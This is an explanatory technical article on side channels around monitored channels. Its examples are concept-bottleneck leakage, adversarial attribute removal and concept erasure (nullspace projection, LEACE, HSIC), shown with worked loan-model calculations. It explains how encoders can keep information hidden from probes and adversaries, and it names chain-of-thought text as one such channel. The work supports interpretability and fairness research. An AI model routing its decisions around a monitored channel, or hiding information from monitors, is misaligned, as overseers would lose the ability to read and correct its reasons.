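# Can training stop a model from routing computation around a monitored channel?

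## What it means for a model to go around a monitored channel

A monitored channel is a part of an AI system that people, or a program working for them, can read and that the designers intend every decision to pass through. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts named concepts and then makes its decision from those predictions. Its channel is the layer of concepts. For example, a bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, then use these to identify the species. In a language model that reasons in text before it answers, the channel is that text, called the chain of thought. In both cases, the channel is meant to let a reader catch a bad reason, correct it, or reject the decision based on it.

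All of this assumes that the model's decision comes from what the reader sees. A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps, using weights that training adjusts to reduce error, and nothing in those steps confines information to the readable part. A side channel is any route by which information about the input reaches the output without passing through the monitored channel. Interpretability researchers have found side channels in concept models. Fairness researchers faced much the same problem earlier, when they tried to keep race or gender out of automated decisions. Both groups want to know whether training can close such a route or only make it harder to detect.

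### A loan model with eleven numbers

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. The network reads the applicant's file and fills in ten yes-or-no reasons: whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, has a guarantor, and so on. Each reason is a number, c₁ to c₁₀, near 1 for yes and near 0 for no. One more neuron (a unit that computes a single number) produces an eleventh value, z, which has no label. The final layer adds everything up,

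score = b + w₁c₁ + … + w₁₀c₁₀ + vz,

where b is a constant and the w's and v are weights. The bank lends if the score is above zero.

Suppose two applicants have the same ten answers, which together with b contribute 0.4 to the score, and v is 3. The applicant with z = 0.2 scores 1.0 and gets the loan. The applicant with z = −0.5 scores −1.1 and is refused, even though the recorded reasons are the same for both.

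This is also a legal problem for a lender. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Its official interpretations, quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), require that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A letter listing only the ten reasons would not meet that requirement here. Loan models with a readable middle layer exist. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents one built from about 10,000 home-equity credit applications, in which every node in the first layer is a meaningful subscale of the kind banks already use. The unlabelled neuron is modelled on an example in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot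 and Marra, 2025). The final layer can ignore every concept if that neuron directly encodes the answer.

The encoder is the part of the network that turns the file into the eleven numbers, which together are a representation of the applicant. To find out whether the representation contains information about a property such as the applicant's gender, a researcher can train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the representation alone (or from z alone). If half the applicants are women and a probe given only z predicts gender correctly for 80% of applicants outside its training data, z contains some information about gender.

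Mutual information measures how much. Write S for gender and H(S) for the uncertainty about it, which is one bit when the two groups are equal in size. Then

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z),

the uncertainty before seeing z minus the uncertainty left afterwards. If z takes only two values and matches gender for 80% of men and 80% of women, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. It is zero only if the two are independent, meaning that seeing z never shifts the odds.

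### Beside the channel and inside it

Disconnecting z would still leave a route open. Suppose the score for "missed a payment" is 0.731. The reader sees only a yes, but the final layer receives the number itself. At three decimal places, 500 different scores, from 0.500 to 0.999, all read as yes, so the exact score can carry almost nine further bits about the applicant. An encoder could output 0.731 for homeowners who missed a payment and 0.912 for tenants who did, and the final sum would differ between the two groups.

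Leakage is information in a representation that is not supposed to carry it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds by comparing the score Ĉᵢ for a concept with the true answer Cᵢ. In task leakage, the score carries more information than the true answer about the outcome Y, here repayment, so I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept carries more information than the true answer about another concept, so I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The definition in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) fits the case of 0.731 more closely. It is I(Y; Ĉ | C), where C is now the concept rounded to yes or no, so it measures how much information the decimals add about repayment beyond the rounded answer.

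Checking that the concepts are correct is not enough to show that a model stays within the monitored channel. Accurate concepts can still leak information, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, and leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance. In one test in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), the concepts were by design unrelated to the label, yet decimal concept scores still gave high accuracy. Yes-or-no versions of the same concepts lowered accuracy to about 0.5, as expected for concepts unrelated to the label.

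Espinosa Zarlenga treats a bypass like z as another place where leakage can occur, which works mathematically. For prevention, it is more useful to treat the bypass and the leaky score separately, since a clean result on one is little evidence about the other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four concept models. The ordinary bottleneck model had a task leakage of 0.0523. The lowest figure, 0.0017, belonged to a model whose concept scores were clean because it predicts its label from the image without using them.

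### Absence, non-use and lasting non-use

A bank that asks its engineers to stop the model from going around the ten reasons could mean any of three things. It could want z to hold no information about the applicant (absence). It could accept that z holds information as long as the decision does not depend on it (non-use). Or it could want z to stay unused even after further training on, say, next year's loans.

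Absence guarantees non-use, because processing cannot create information about the input. Information theorists call this rule the data processing inequality, and the proof is short. Let R be everything the final layer reads, D the decision and S any fact about the applicant. The information that R and D together hold about S splits in two ways:

I(S; R) + I(S; D | R) = I(S; D) + I(S; R | D).

The network computes D from R alone, so anyone who knows R learns nothing more about S from D, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. So I(S; R) ≥ I(S; D), and if R contains no information about gender, the decision contains none either. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applies the same reasoning to whole networks and concludes that higher layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer has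 lost.

Their argument requires each layer to read only the layer before it. Many networks have skip connections, which carry data past intermediate layers, and *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) confirmed in experiments on one such design that some of the inequalities fail. So R has to include everything that feeds the decision, and a check has to cover all of it at once. For example, suppose that in the loan model half the men and half the women have a guarantor, and that z is +1 for women with a guarantor and men without one, and −1 for everybody else. Then z and the guarantor answer are each independent of gender. But if the score is twice the guarantor answer plus z, women with a guarantor score 3, women without one score −1, and all men score 1. The bank refuses half the women and none of the men, though a probe on z alone would find no information about gender.

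The rule also concerns information in the full mathematical sense, which can exceed what a given probe can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in cipher. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing from them. Decryption makes the information usable without adding to it. A later layer can likewise make information in z usable, so a probe's failure to find information does not prove that z lacks it.

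The converse of the rule does not hold, because if v is zero, the decision ignores z whatever z contains. Non-use depends on what the final layer does with z, while absence depends on z itself, so evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. The natural way to check non-use is to replace z with a value unrelated to the applicant and see whether any decision changes. Debot and Marra add a case in which z contains only what the ten reasons already contain, but the final layer gives every reason a weight of zero and relies on z. No extra information has come in, but a reader of the weights still cannot tell how any reason counted, because an unreadable part of the network combined them.

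Further training can end non-use. With the usual loss, the slope of the loss with respect to v is the average of (p − y)z, where p is the predicted probability of repayment and y is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. When v is zero, this slope is nonzero if z correlates with the errors left after predicting from the ten reasons, so the next training step moves v away from zero. True absence persists through that step because z contains nothing for the model to pick up. Retraining the encoder could end true absence, though, because the encoder can draw on the whole file.

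Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, found in practice that information can go unused and still be present in a representation. They tested eight methods for removing a protected attribute (a property such as race or gender that a decision is meant to ignore) on six datasets, and used automated model search to try to recover the attribute from the resulting representations. On COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, one method could reach fair decisions even though the attribute was still recoverable from its representation. They concluded that such representations are not safe to share for training new models. They also suggested that the decisions had looked fair because, where the attribute and the outcome are correlated, a classifier will treat the groups alike if it is simply weak.

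### Why ordinary training leaves the side path open

The training loss depends only on the final probability. If two networks agree on every applicant's probability, they have the same loss, even if the information took different routes through them. Concept models usually add a second term for predicting the concepts correctly, which constrains c₁ to c₁₀ but not z.

The neuron z often lowers the loss, because ten reasons rarely capture everything in a file that predicts repayment, and the remainder can reach the decision only through z or through leaky scores. The neuron can help even when the reasons are complete. Debot and Marra consider an outcome that is positive when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express that, but an encoder can compute the combination and pass the result through the side channel.

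In the remaining case, the concepts suffice and the final layer is flexible enough to combine them, so a side channel offers no advantage. Debot and Marra tested this with pairs of handwritten digits, where the task is to give the sum and the concepts are the digits that appear. Models trained only for accuracy still relied significantly on the side channel. The set-up may have encouraged this. To guard against leakage, Debot and Marra stopped the task's training signal from passing back through the concepts, so the side channel was the only part of the representation that the signal could shape. Even so, the result shows that a network can end up using a side channel it doesn't need.

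### The fairness record and four proposed answers

Fairness research has the longest record of testing whether training can do better. Its problem is similar to the bank's, but the unwanted information is a named attribute with a label for each person, so anyone can measure how much remains. Deleting the attribute from the file fails because it can be inferred from other features. Cerrato and colleagues give the example of ZIP codes and ethnicity in the US, and *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) says it is well documented that deletion is not enough. Since about 2013, researchers have therefore trained encoders to remove the attribute, then checked whether a classifier could still find it.

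In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) test whether an encoder's output still reveals an attribute. They freeze the trained encoder and train a new probe, the attacker, to predict the attribute from its output. They count the attribute as leaked if the attacker beats chance on unseen examples, and as guarded if no classifier can be trained to do so. In one test, they trained an encoder only to classify tweets as positive or negative, on data balanced so that knowing the author's race didn't help. An attacker could still recover the author's race 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The race labels came partly from the words in the tweets, which makes this an easy case for the attacker. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still follows this routine, removing an attribute during training and then using linear probes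 to verify the removal.

The bank's requirement is broader than the one in these studies. Fairness methods try to exclude one labelled attribute, while a monitored channel is supposed to exclude everything outside its list, and nobody has labels for all of that. Failure to exclude a single attribute therefore suggests that the broader requirement won't be met either, but success with one attribute only partly carries over.

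Researchers have proposed four solutions. Adversarial training adds a probe during training and penalises the encoder whenever the probe succeeds. Concept erasure uses projection to remove the directions in the representation from which a classifier could read the property. A third approach keeps the side channel but penalises or limits its use, for instance by switching the whole channel off at random during training, as in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). The fourth designs the model without a side channel, so the final layer receives the ten reasons, perhaps rounded to yes or no, but not z.

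## Training against an adversary

Adversarial training aims for the absence of gender information from the representation, the strongest of the three properties the bank could ask for. It adds a probe, called the adversary, that learns to predict the applicant's gender from the representation. Training also adjusts the encoder to make repayment easier to predict and gender harder to predict.

This approach spares engineers from having to list the proxies for gender in a loan file, because the adversary is trained to find them, including combinations of entries that an engineer would overlook. The encoder can also reorganise what it keeps, so information about repayment may survive in a form that no longer reveals gender. A fixed edit lacks this flexibility, and it can stop working if the encoder keeps learning, because the encoder can move private information into directions that the edit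 does not erase (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*).

### From domain adaptation to fairness

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in 1991 to make the parts of a representation independent of one another. Its modern form comes from domain adaptation, the problem of making a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as synthetic images, work on another, such as photographs. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, added a second classifier that learned to tell the two kinds of data apart, and trained the features to make it fail. Edwards and Storkey had the second classifier predict gender or race instead. They hoped one party could make a representation fair and another could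 then train any classifier on it.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary the model's prediction instead. For a model predicting high incomes from census data, the gap between men's and women's false positive rates fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, while accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%.

But an adversary at the output would not keep gender out of the bank's computation, as a toy example from the same work illustrates. The model received a protected variable r and another input u that was correlated with it. Ordinary training gave each a weight of about 0.7. Adversarial training gave u a weight of about 0.6 and r a weight of about −0.6, so the model made its prediction independent of r by using r to cancel the part of u that r explained. To keep gender out of the computation, the adversary has to read everything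 that the final layer reads.

### One training step

Let θ stand for the encoder's weights, ψ for the final layer's and φ for the adversary's. The two-player objective is

min over θ, ψ and max over φ of L_task(θ, ψ) − λ L_adv(θ, φ).

L_task is the error in predicting repayment. L_adv is the adversary's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the adversary gives to an applicant's true gender. L_adv enters the objective with a minus sign, so the adversary maximises the objective by lowering its own loss, while the encoder can reduce the objective by raising that loss. The weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the error in predicting repayment.

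Training software normally makes every weight lower the same loss. Ganin and Lempitsky got around this with a gradient reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass, it passes the representation on unchanged. On the backward pass, which works out how each weight affects the loss, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. With step size μ, one step is

φ ← φ − μ ∂L_adv/∂φ

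ψ ← ψ − μ ∂L_task/∂ψ

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ).

Suppose the adversary reads only z, the unlabelled neuron in the loan model, and gives the probability that the applicant is a woman as 1/(1 + e^(−az)), with a = 0.8. A woman with z = 1 gets a probability of 0.69. The slope of the adversary's loss with respect to a is −0.31 (using natural logarithms), so the adversary raises a, which increases that probability. The slope with respect to z is −0.31 × 0.8, or about −0.25, so a higher z would make her gender easier to predict. The encoder receives this slope with its sign flipped and scaled by λ, so it changes its weights to lower her z. For a man with z = −1, the same calculation pushes z up. The two groups move towards each other unless the repayment term pulls them apart.

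### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

The adversary's loss has two parts:

L_adv = H(S | R) + D.

H(S | R) is the uncertainty about gender that remains after seeing R, and D is the adversary's extra loss from predicting the wrong probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, averaged over applicants, and it is zero only if the two match.

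For a perfect adversary, D is zero and its loss is H(S | R) = H(S) − I(S; R). H(S) depends only on who applies, so each bit the encoder adds to this loss reduces the mutual information by one bit. When z matches gender for 80% of each group, the loss is 0.72 bits. Once the encoder has raised it to one bit, R contains no information about gender, and by the data processing inequality, neither does the decision.

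Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, derived the encoder's objective in this form, and Zhang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for predictions. *TEA* (2026), a method for removing concepts from the text encoders of image generators, uses the same argument in an equilibrium proof that also assumes enough capacity in both networks.

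Partial removal can also help. Edwards and Storkey showed that if the final layer belongs to a given set of classifiers, the gap in approval rates between two groups cannot exceed the largest gap any classifier in that set could produce. With equal numbers of men and women, if the best classifier in the set identifies gender correctly 55% of the time, the approval rates differ by at most 10 percentage points.

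Even a perfect adversary does not always make the encoder remove an attribute completely. Xie and colleagues distinguish attributes that are irrelevant to the task, such as lighting in face recognition, from attributes that help predict the outcome, as they often do in fairness problems. When the attribute helps, training reaches a compromise between prediction and removal that depends on λ.

### Where the assumptions fail

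The proof needs an adversary that is optimal at every step, networks with enough capacity, enough data, and a label for the attribute.

If the adversary is not optimal, the encoder can raise its loss either by raising H(S | R), which removes information, or by raising D, which only makes the adversary's predictions worse. Suppose the encoder reverses the sign of z, so that the values that used to indicate women now indicate men. An adversary still using the old rule drops from 80% accuracy to 20%, and its loss rises from 0.72 to 1.92 bits, even though z contains exactly as much information about gender as before. Removing that information completely would have raised the loss only to one bit, so the objective rewards the reversal more than removal until the adversary learns the new rule.

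Accuracy below 50% on a balanced two-valued attribute also counts as leakage, because anyone can reverse the answers of a classifier that is right 20% of the time and be right 80% of the time. In one configuration that Elazar and Goldberg tested, the attacker scored 7.2 points below chance on gender, which is as informative as scoring 57.2%.

Edwards and Storkey call it unrealistic to expect the adversary to be optimal at every step, so they alternate single updates of the two sides instead. They also describe the two sides as difficult to balance, because a very good adversary gives the encoder weak gradients and a poor one gives it uninformative gradients. Zhang and colleagues' convergence argument requires the adversary's loss to be convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that neural networks mostly violate this condition, and describe the training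 as "hard to get right and often touchy".

A high adversary loss at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of removal. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as tissue type. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, and they took this as a sign that the encoder had suppressed the attributes. An encoder that kept the attributes in a form its adversary had not learned to read could produce the same curve, and they note elsewhere that such representations may still leak.

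An adversary with limited capacity can miss information even after it has finished learning. Suppose z is 0 for every man, and +1 or −1 equally often for women. An adversary that can only weight z and add a constant does best by giving everyone a 50% probability of being a woman, for a loss of one bit. An adversary that could square z would identify everybody's gender. The bank's final layer can discriminate without squaring z, by computing 2z − 1, which leads it to refuse every man and half the women. Edwards and Storkey's bound does not rule this out, because it depends on the accuracy of the best classifier in the set (here 75%), while the adversary minimises cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that defeating a linear adversary establishes only that no linear relationship remains.

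The capacity of the classifier used in the final test matters for the same reason. Xie and colleagues trained their fairness encoders against a three-layer network, then checked the results with logistic regression, a simpler classifier that was unlikely to detect information that the adversary had missed.

Training data is scarcest for unusual cases. Elazar and Goldberg found that tweets whose authors' race remained consistently predictable contained rarer words than other tweets. They suggest that rare words strongly associated with one group had received too few training updates. An unusual employer in a loan file could cause the same problem. Eid and colleagues address this by applying their privacy penalty to the most exposed 10% of examples rather than to the average.

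The label is the hardest requirement to meet for a monitored channel, because the bank wants to exclude everything outside its ten reasons. A variant by Zhang and colleagues suggests a way to express that goal. They gave the adversary the true outcome as well as the prediction, so that it could benefit only from what the prediction added. The bank could likewise give its adversary the ten rounded answers and have it use z to reconstruct the rest of the file. If a perfect adversary predicted the rest of the file no better with z than without it, z would contain nothing beyond the ten answers. But that adversary would have to be optimal at predicting a whole file, which is far harder than for one yes-or-no attribute.

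### Stronger adversaries and current methods

Most proposed remedies keep the objective and improve the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once, which helped in some cases but never removed the attribute completely. Several adversaries may all learn the same thing, so Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, trained theirs to learn orthogonal internal representations. This reduced bias more than standard adversarial training and made training more stable. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) proposes training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries.

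In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) deal more directly with an encoder that stays ahead of its adversary. They reward the encoder when the adversary's predictions are uncertain rather than wrong, so the encoder gains nothing by reversing a code. The adversary also trains on stored representations from earlier steps, which helps it keep track of where the attribute was previously encoded. They applied the method to face-recognition data and then trained four kinds of attacker. At a setting where the best attacker identified gender at most 52.5% of the time, the system recognised 82.4% of true matches at a low false-match rate, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method.

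That is close to removal, at least for one labelled attribute and the attackers they tried. The setting probably helped, because the method learns only a linear map on top of a frozen network, which leaves less room to re-encode gender than training a whole encoder would. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the gain over earlier methods to the map's starting point and a term that preserves identity, rather than to the changes in the adversary.

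Eid and colleagues combined adversarial training with repeated erasure by projection, updating a linear and a nonlinear adversary three times for each update of the encoder. On photographs of faces, where the task was to detect smiling, an attacker identified gender 54.8% of the time, less than the 58.0% achievable from the smile label alone. But the attacker did only 2.1 points better against a model with no privacy mechanism, so there was little gender information to remove. It did 15.8 points better against a model with gradient reversal but no projection, which therefore leaked more than the unprotected model.

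In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used gradient reversal on 24,000 synthetic CVs with deliberately biased scores. They measured the gap between the shares of the best-qualified men and women who reached the model's top 100. With the widely used text encoder RoBERTa, gradient reversal reduced this gap from 54.5 to 21.2 percentage points. Removing names, pronouns and titles from the biographies instead reduced it to 12.9. Adding gradient reversal to that removal widened the gap to 25.0, although this last effect varied between encoders. These figures measure bias in the model's scores, so they do not show whether its representation still contained gender.

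*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test on language models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to summarise hospital records, and used gradient reversal to hide the patient's recorded race in one internal vector, the one computed just before the model starts writing. With five equally common groups, chance is 20%. At the best checkpoint, newly trained linear and nonlinear probes scored 20.3% and 20.6% on that vector. After another 800 training steps, the nonlinear probe's score had risen to 22.8%, about the same as for models trained without the adversary. Even at the best checkpoint, a linear probe still predicted race correctly about 32% of the time from the average of the model's internal vectors over the same text. When the adversary was aimed at that average instead, the lowest accuracy was 30.8%.

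## Erasing information by projection

Adversarial training tests an encoder only against opponents that somebody has trained, so another opponent might still succeed. Concept erasure by projection instead edits a finished encoder's output with a fixed formula. This avoids having to balance two networks, and for linear readers a proof can replace the adversary. A linear reader computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation and adds a constant. The bank's final layer computes its score this way, so a guarantee against every linear reader seems to be what the bank needs.

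### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection. Each round starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender from the representation x. The classifier's weights form a vector w, and its answer depends on x only through the weighted sum w·x. The round then subtracts from x its component along w:

x ← x − (w·x / w·w) w.

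After the projection, w·x is zero for every applicant, so the classifier gives everybody the same answer. The nullspace of w is the set of all vectors x for which w·x is zero. Other directions may still predict gender, so the next round trains a new classifier on the projected data and removes its direction too. For a yes-or-no attribute, each round removes one dimension from the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the rounds together are equivalent to a single projection, which the bank could store and apply to every new file. They aim for linear guardedness, which they define as no linear classifier predicting the attribute more accurately than always guessing the larger group would.

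Suppose half the applicants are women and an encoder outputs two numbers, x₁ and x₂, for each applicant. x₂ is 1 for homeowners and −1 for tenants, and half the men and half the women own their homes. x₁ is x₂ + e, where e is 1 for three quarters of the women and one quarter of the men, and −1 for everybody else. These proportions are the same among homeowners and tenants. A logistic regression trained to predict gender gives x₁ and x₂ equal and opposite weights, because x₁ − x₂ equals e, and is correct 75% of the time.

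Removing the direction (1, −1) moves an applicant at (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), and in general leaves x₂ + e/2 in both positions. Gender still isn't guarded, because guessing "woman" whenever this value exceeds 1 is right 62.5% of the time. A second round removes the only remaining direction and puts every applicant at (0, 0), which also erases homeownership, even though it had nothing to do with gender.

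On real data, the procedure can take hundreds of rounds, though Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 on GloVe, a set of word vectors, to remove the difference between words that lean towards "he" and those that lean towards "she". A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. Directions learned from data worked much better than hand-picked ones. Ten rounds lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

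After all 35 rounds, however, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, also a nonlinear classifier, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so a researcher who had tried only the support vector machine would have concluded that the gender information had been removed.

### Equal averages are enough

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a representation guards gender against all linear predictors if and only if its average is the same for men and women. Guarding gender means that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. A convex function curves upwards or is straight. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the error rate is not, so the definition does not cover accuracy.

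The proof that equal averages suffice takes a few lines. Let R be the representation, S the gender, L a convex loss and η(R) = b + AR any linear predictor. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applying it separately to men and women gives

E[L(η(R), S)] = E_S[ E[L(η(R), S) | S] ]

≥ E_S[ L(E[η(R) | S], S) ] (Jensen's inequality)

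= E_S[ L(b + A E[R | S], S) ] (η is linear)

= E_S[ L(b + A E[R], S) ] (the averages are equal).

The last line is the loss of a predictor that outputs b + A E[R] for every input, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant one.

For the converse, start from the best constant guess p under cross-entropy, with S equal to 1 for women and 0 for men. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − S)R], which equals −Cov(R, S). If this covariance isn't zero, a small change in the weights beats the constant. For each number Rᵢ in the representation,

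Cov(Rᵢ, S) = P(S = 1) (E[Rᵢ | S = 1] − E[Rᵢ]),

so zero covariance and equal averages are the same condition. The bank can check it by comparing two averages, with no adversary to train.

The theorem also explains the wasted round in the example. Women average 0.5 on x₁ and men −0.5, while both average zero on x₂, so the averages differ only along (1, 0). But the classifier's weights point along (1, −1), because it uses x₂ to cancel the homeownership part of x₁. Removing the classifier's direction leaves a gap of 0.5 between the averages in both positions, whereas removing (1, 0) would have eliminated the gap in one step.

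### The smallest edit that works

Many edits make the averages equal, including one that sets everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the representation. Let μ be the average representation, Σ its covariance matrix and σ the list of its covariances with gender. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

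Here W = (Σ^(1/2))⁺ is a whitening transformation, which makes the numbers uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, and the sign ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that exists even for singular matrices. In the whitened space, only the direction Wσ covaries with gender, and P projects onto it. W⁺ converts the result back to the original units, and the formula subtracts it from x. For a single yes-or-no attribute and an invertible Σ, this simplifies to

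r(x) = x − σ [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ].

In the example, μ is zero, the covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and the covariances with gender are (0.25, 0). The inverse of the matrix is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so

σᵀΣ⁻¹x = 0.25(x₁ − x₂) and σᵀΣ⁻¹σ = 0.0625.

The formula therefore subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0) and maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). It changes x₁ by e, which is always 1 or −1, so the mean squared change is 1. The mean squared change is 2 for dropping x₁, which replaces it with zero, and 3 for the two rounds of nullspace projection. LEACE makes a smaller change than dropping x₁ because it replaces x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂, so a final layer that already has a weight for x₁ still receives the homeownership part. Belrose and colleagues use a mirror image of this example to explain why the best edit is generally not a perpendicular projection.

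LEACE removed one dimension from vector representations of short biographies produced by BERT, a widely used text encoder, and brought a linear classifier's accuracy on gender down to chance. The accuracy of a classifier predicting each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Iterative nullspace projection had not brought gender accuracy down to chance after removing 100 dimensions. To erase grammatical categories such as noun and verb, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the categories partly readable. Because LEACE removes less information, it is also practical to apply at every layer of a language model.

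The theorem applies to true averages and covariances, but the bank has to estimate these from past applicants. After it applies the formula, men's and women's averages are exactly equal in the files it used for the estimates, but only approximately equal in new files. For a number with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages of 5,000 men and 5,000 women has a sampling error of about 0.02. A change in who applies could produce a larger gap. Ravfogel and colleagues give the same warning about their method, which assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the training data.

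### What equal averages leave readable

Section one's example with the guarantor and the unlabelled neuron shows how much a linear guarantee can miss. Let x₁ be the guarantor answer, coded as 1 or −1, and let x₂ be z. Across men and women together, the two numbers behave like independent fair coin flips, but they match for every woman and differ for every man. Men and women both average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, yet the product x₁x₂ is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

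The bank's final layer discriminated in that example without computing the product. The theorem guarantees only that men's and women's scores have the same average. They did, but the cut-off at zero still excluded half the women and no men. The guarantee covers the linear score but not the yes-or-no decision that the bank bases on it.

That decision predicts gender correctly 75% of the time, so the accuracy-based definition would have excluded it. Iterative nullspace projection is meant to satisfy that definition but would fail here, because logistic regression finds weights of zero on these data and the procedure has no direction to remove.

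An edit can even make gender easier for a nonlinear reader to find. Belrose and colleagues derive a second formula for when the attribute is known at the time of the edit. It subtracts from each person's value the difference between their group's average and the overall average, and it is the smallest edit that removes the covariance. In the homeownership example, it lowers x₁ by 0.5 for women and raises it by 0.5 for men, a mean squared change of only 0.25. Women's possible values become 1.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and men's become 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The two groups no longer share any values, so a nonlinear reader can identify everyone's gender, whereas the best reader was right 75% of the time before the edit.

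The mismatch between the guarantee and its effect on decisions is milder in the biographies. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap in how well the profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession. LEACE cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors. The vectors still met the linear condition, which applies across the whole population and not within each profession.

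Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping every nonlinear reader without destroying other information is computationally intractable, unless the designers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold gender in encrypted form, and an eraser would first have to break the cipher. Earlier researchers tried kernel methods, which apply nonlinear functions to the representation and then erase linearly in the resulting space. These methods protect against readers that are linear in that space, but the protection carries over poorly to other kernels.

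### Measuring nonlinear dependence

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) use a method called Obliviator to try to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero only when the representation R and the attribute S are fully independent. HSIC extends the covariance condition from R and S themselves to smooth functions of them. It covers every function f of R and g of S in two large families, and adds up the squared strengths of all the separate ways in which f(R) and g(S) vary together.

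Computing it doesn't require a search through the functions. For n applicants, let K be a table of how similar each pair's representations are, and L a table of how similar their attributes are. Then the sample estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH),

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. With equal numbers of men and women, and L equal to 1 for a pair of the same gender and 0 otherwise, this is a quarter of the difference between two averages: the similarity of same-gender pairs and the similarity of mixed pairs.

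In the guarantor example, whether HSIC detects the dependence that LEACE missed depends on the choice of similarity. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two applicants, their similarity is 1 if x₁ and x₂ both match, 0.37 if one differs and 0.14 if both differ. Applicants of the same gender match on both numbers or on neither, so their similarity averages 0.57. Applicants of different genders always differ on exactly one, so their similarity is 0.37. HSIC is therefore 0.05, which reveals the dependence. With the ordinary product x·x′ as the similarity, both averages are zero, so HSIC is also zero and the dependence goes undetected.

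Obliviator lowers this measure over many rounds. Each round first trains a small encoder, with output T, to minimise

HSIC(T, S) − τ₁ HSIC(T, R) − τ₂ HSIC(T, Rᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(T, Y).

R is the original representation, Rᵢ is the input to the current round and Y is the outcome, such as profession. The τ's set how strongly training rewards the encoder for keeping information about each. Without outcome labels, the term for Y is omitted. Next, the round selects the functions of T that vary most strongly with R, Rᵢ and Y, among those with zero estimated covariance with the attribute. This is again a projection, but in a space of nonlinear functions. The values of the selected functions become the input to the next round.

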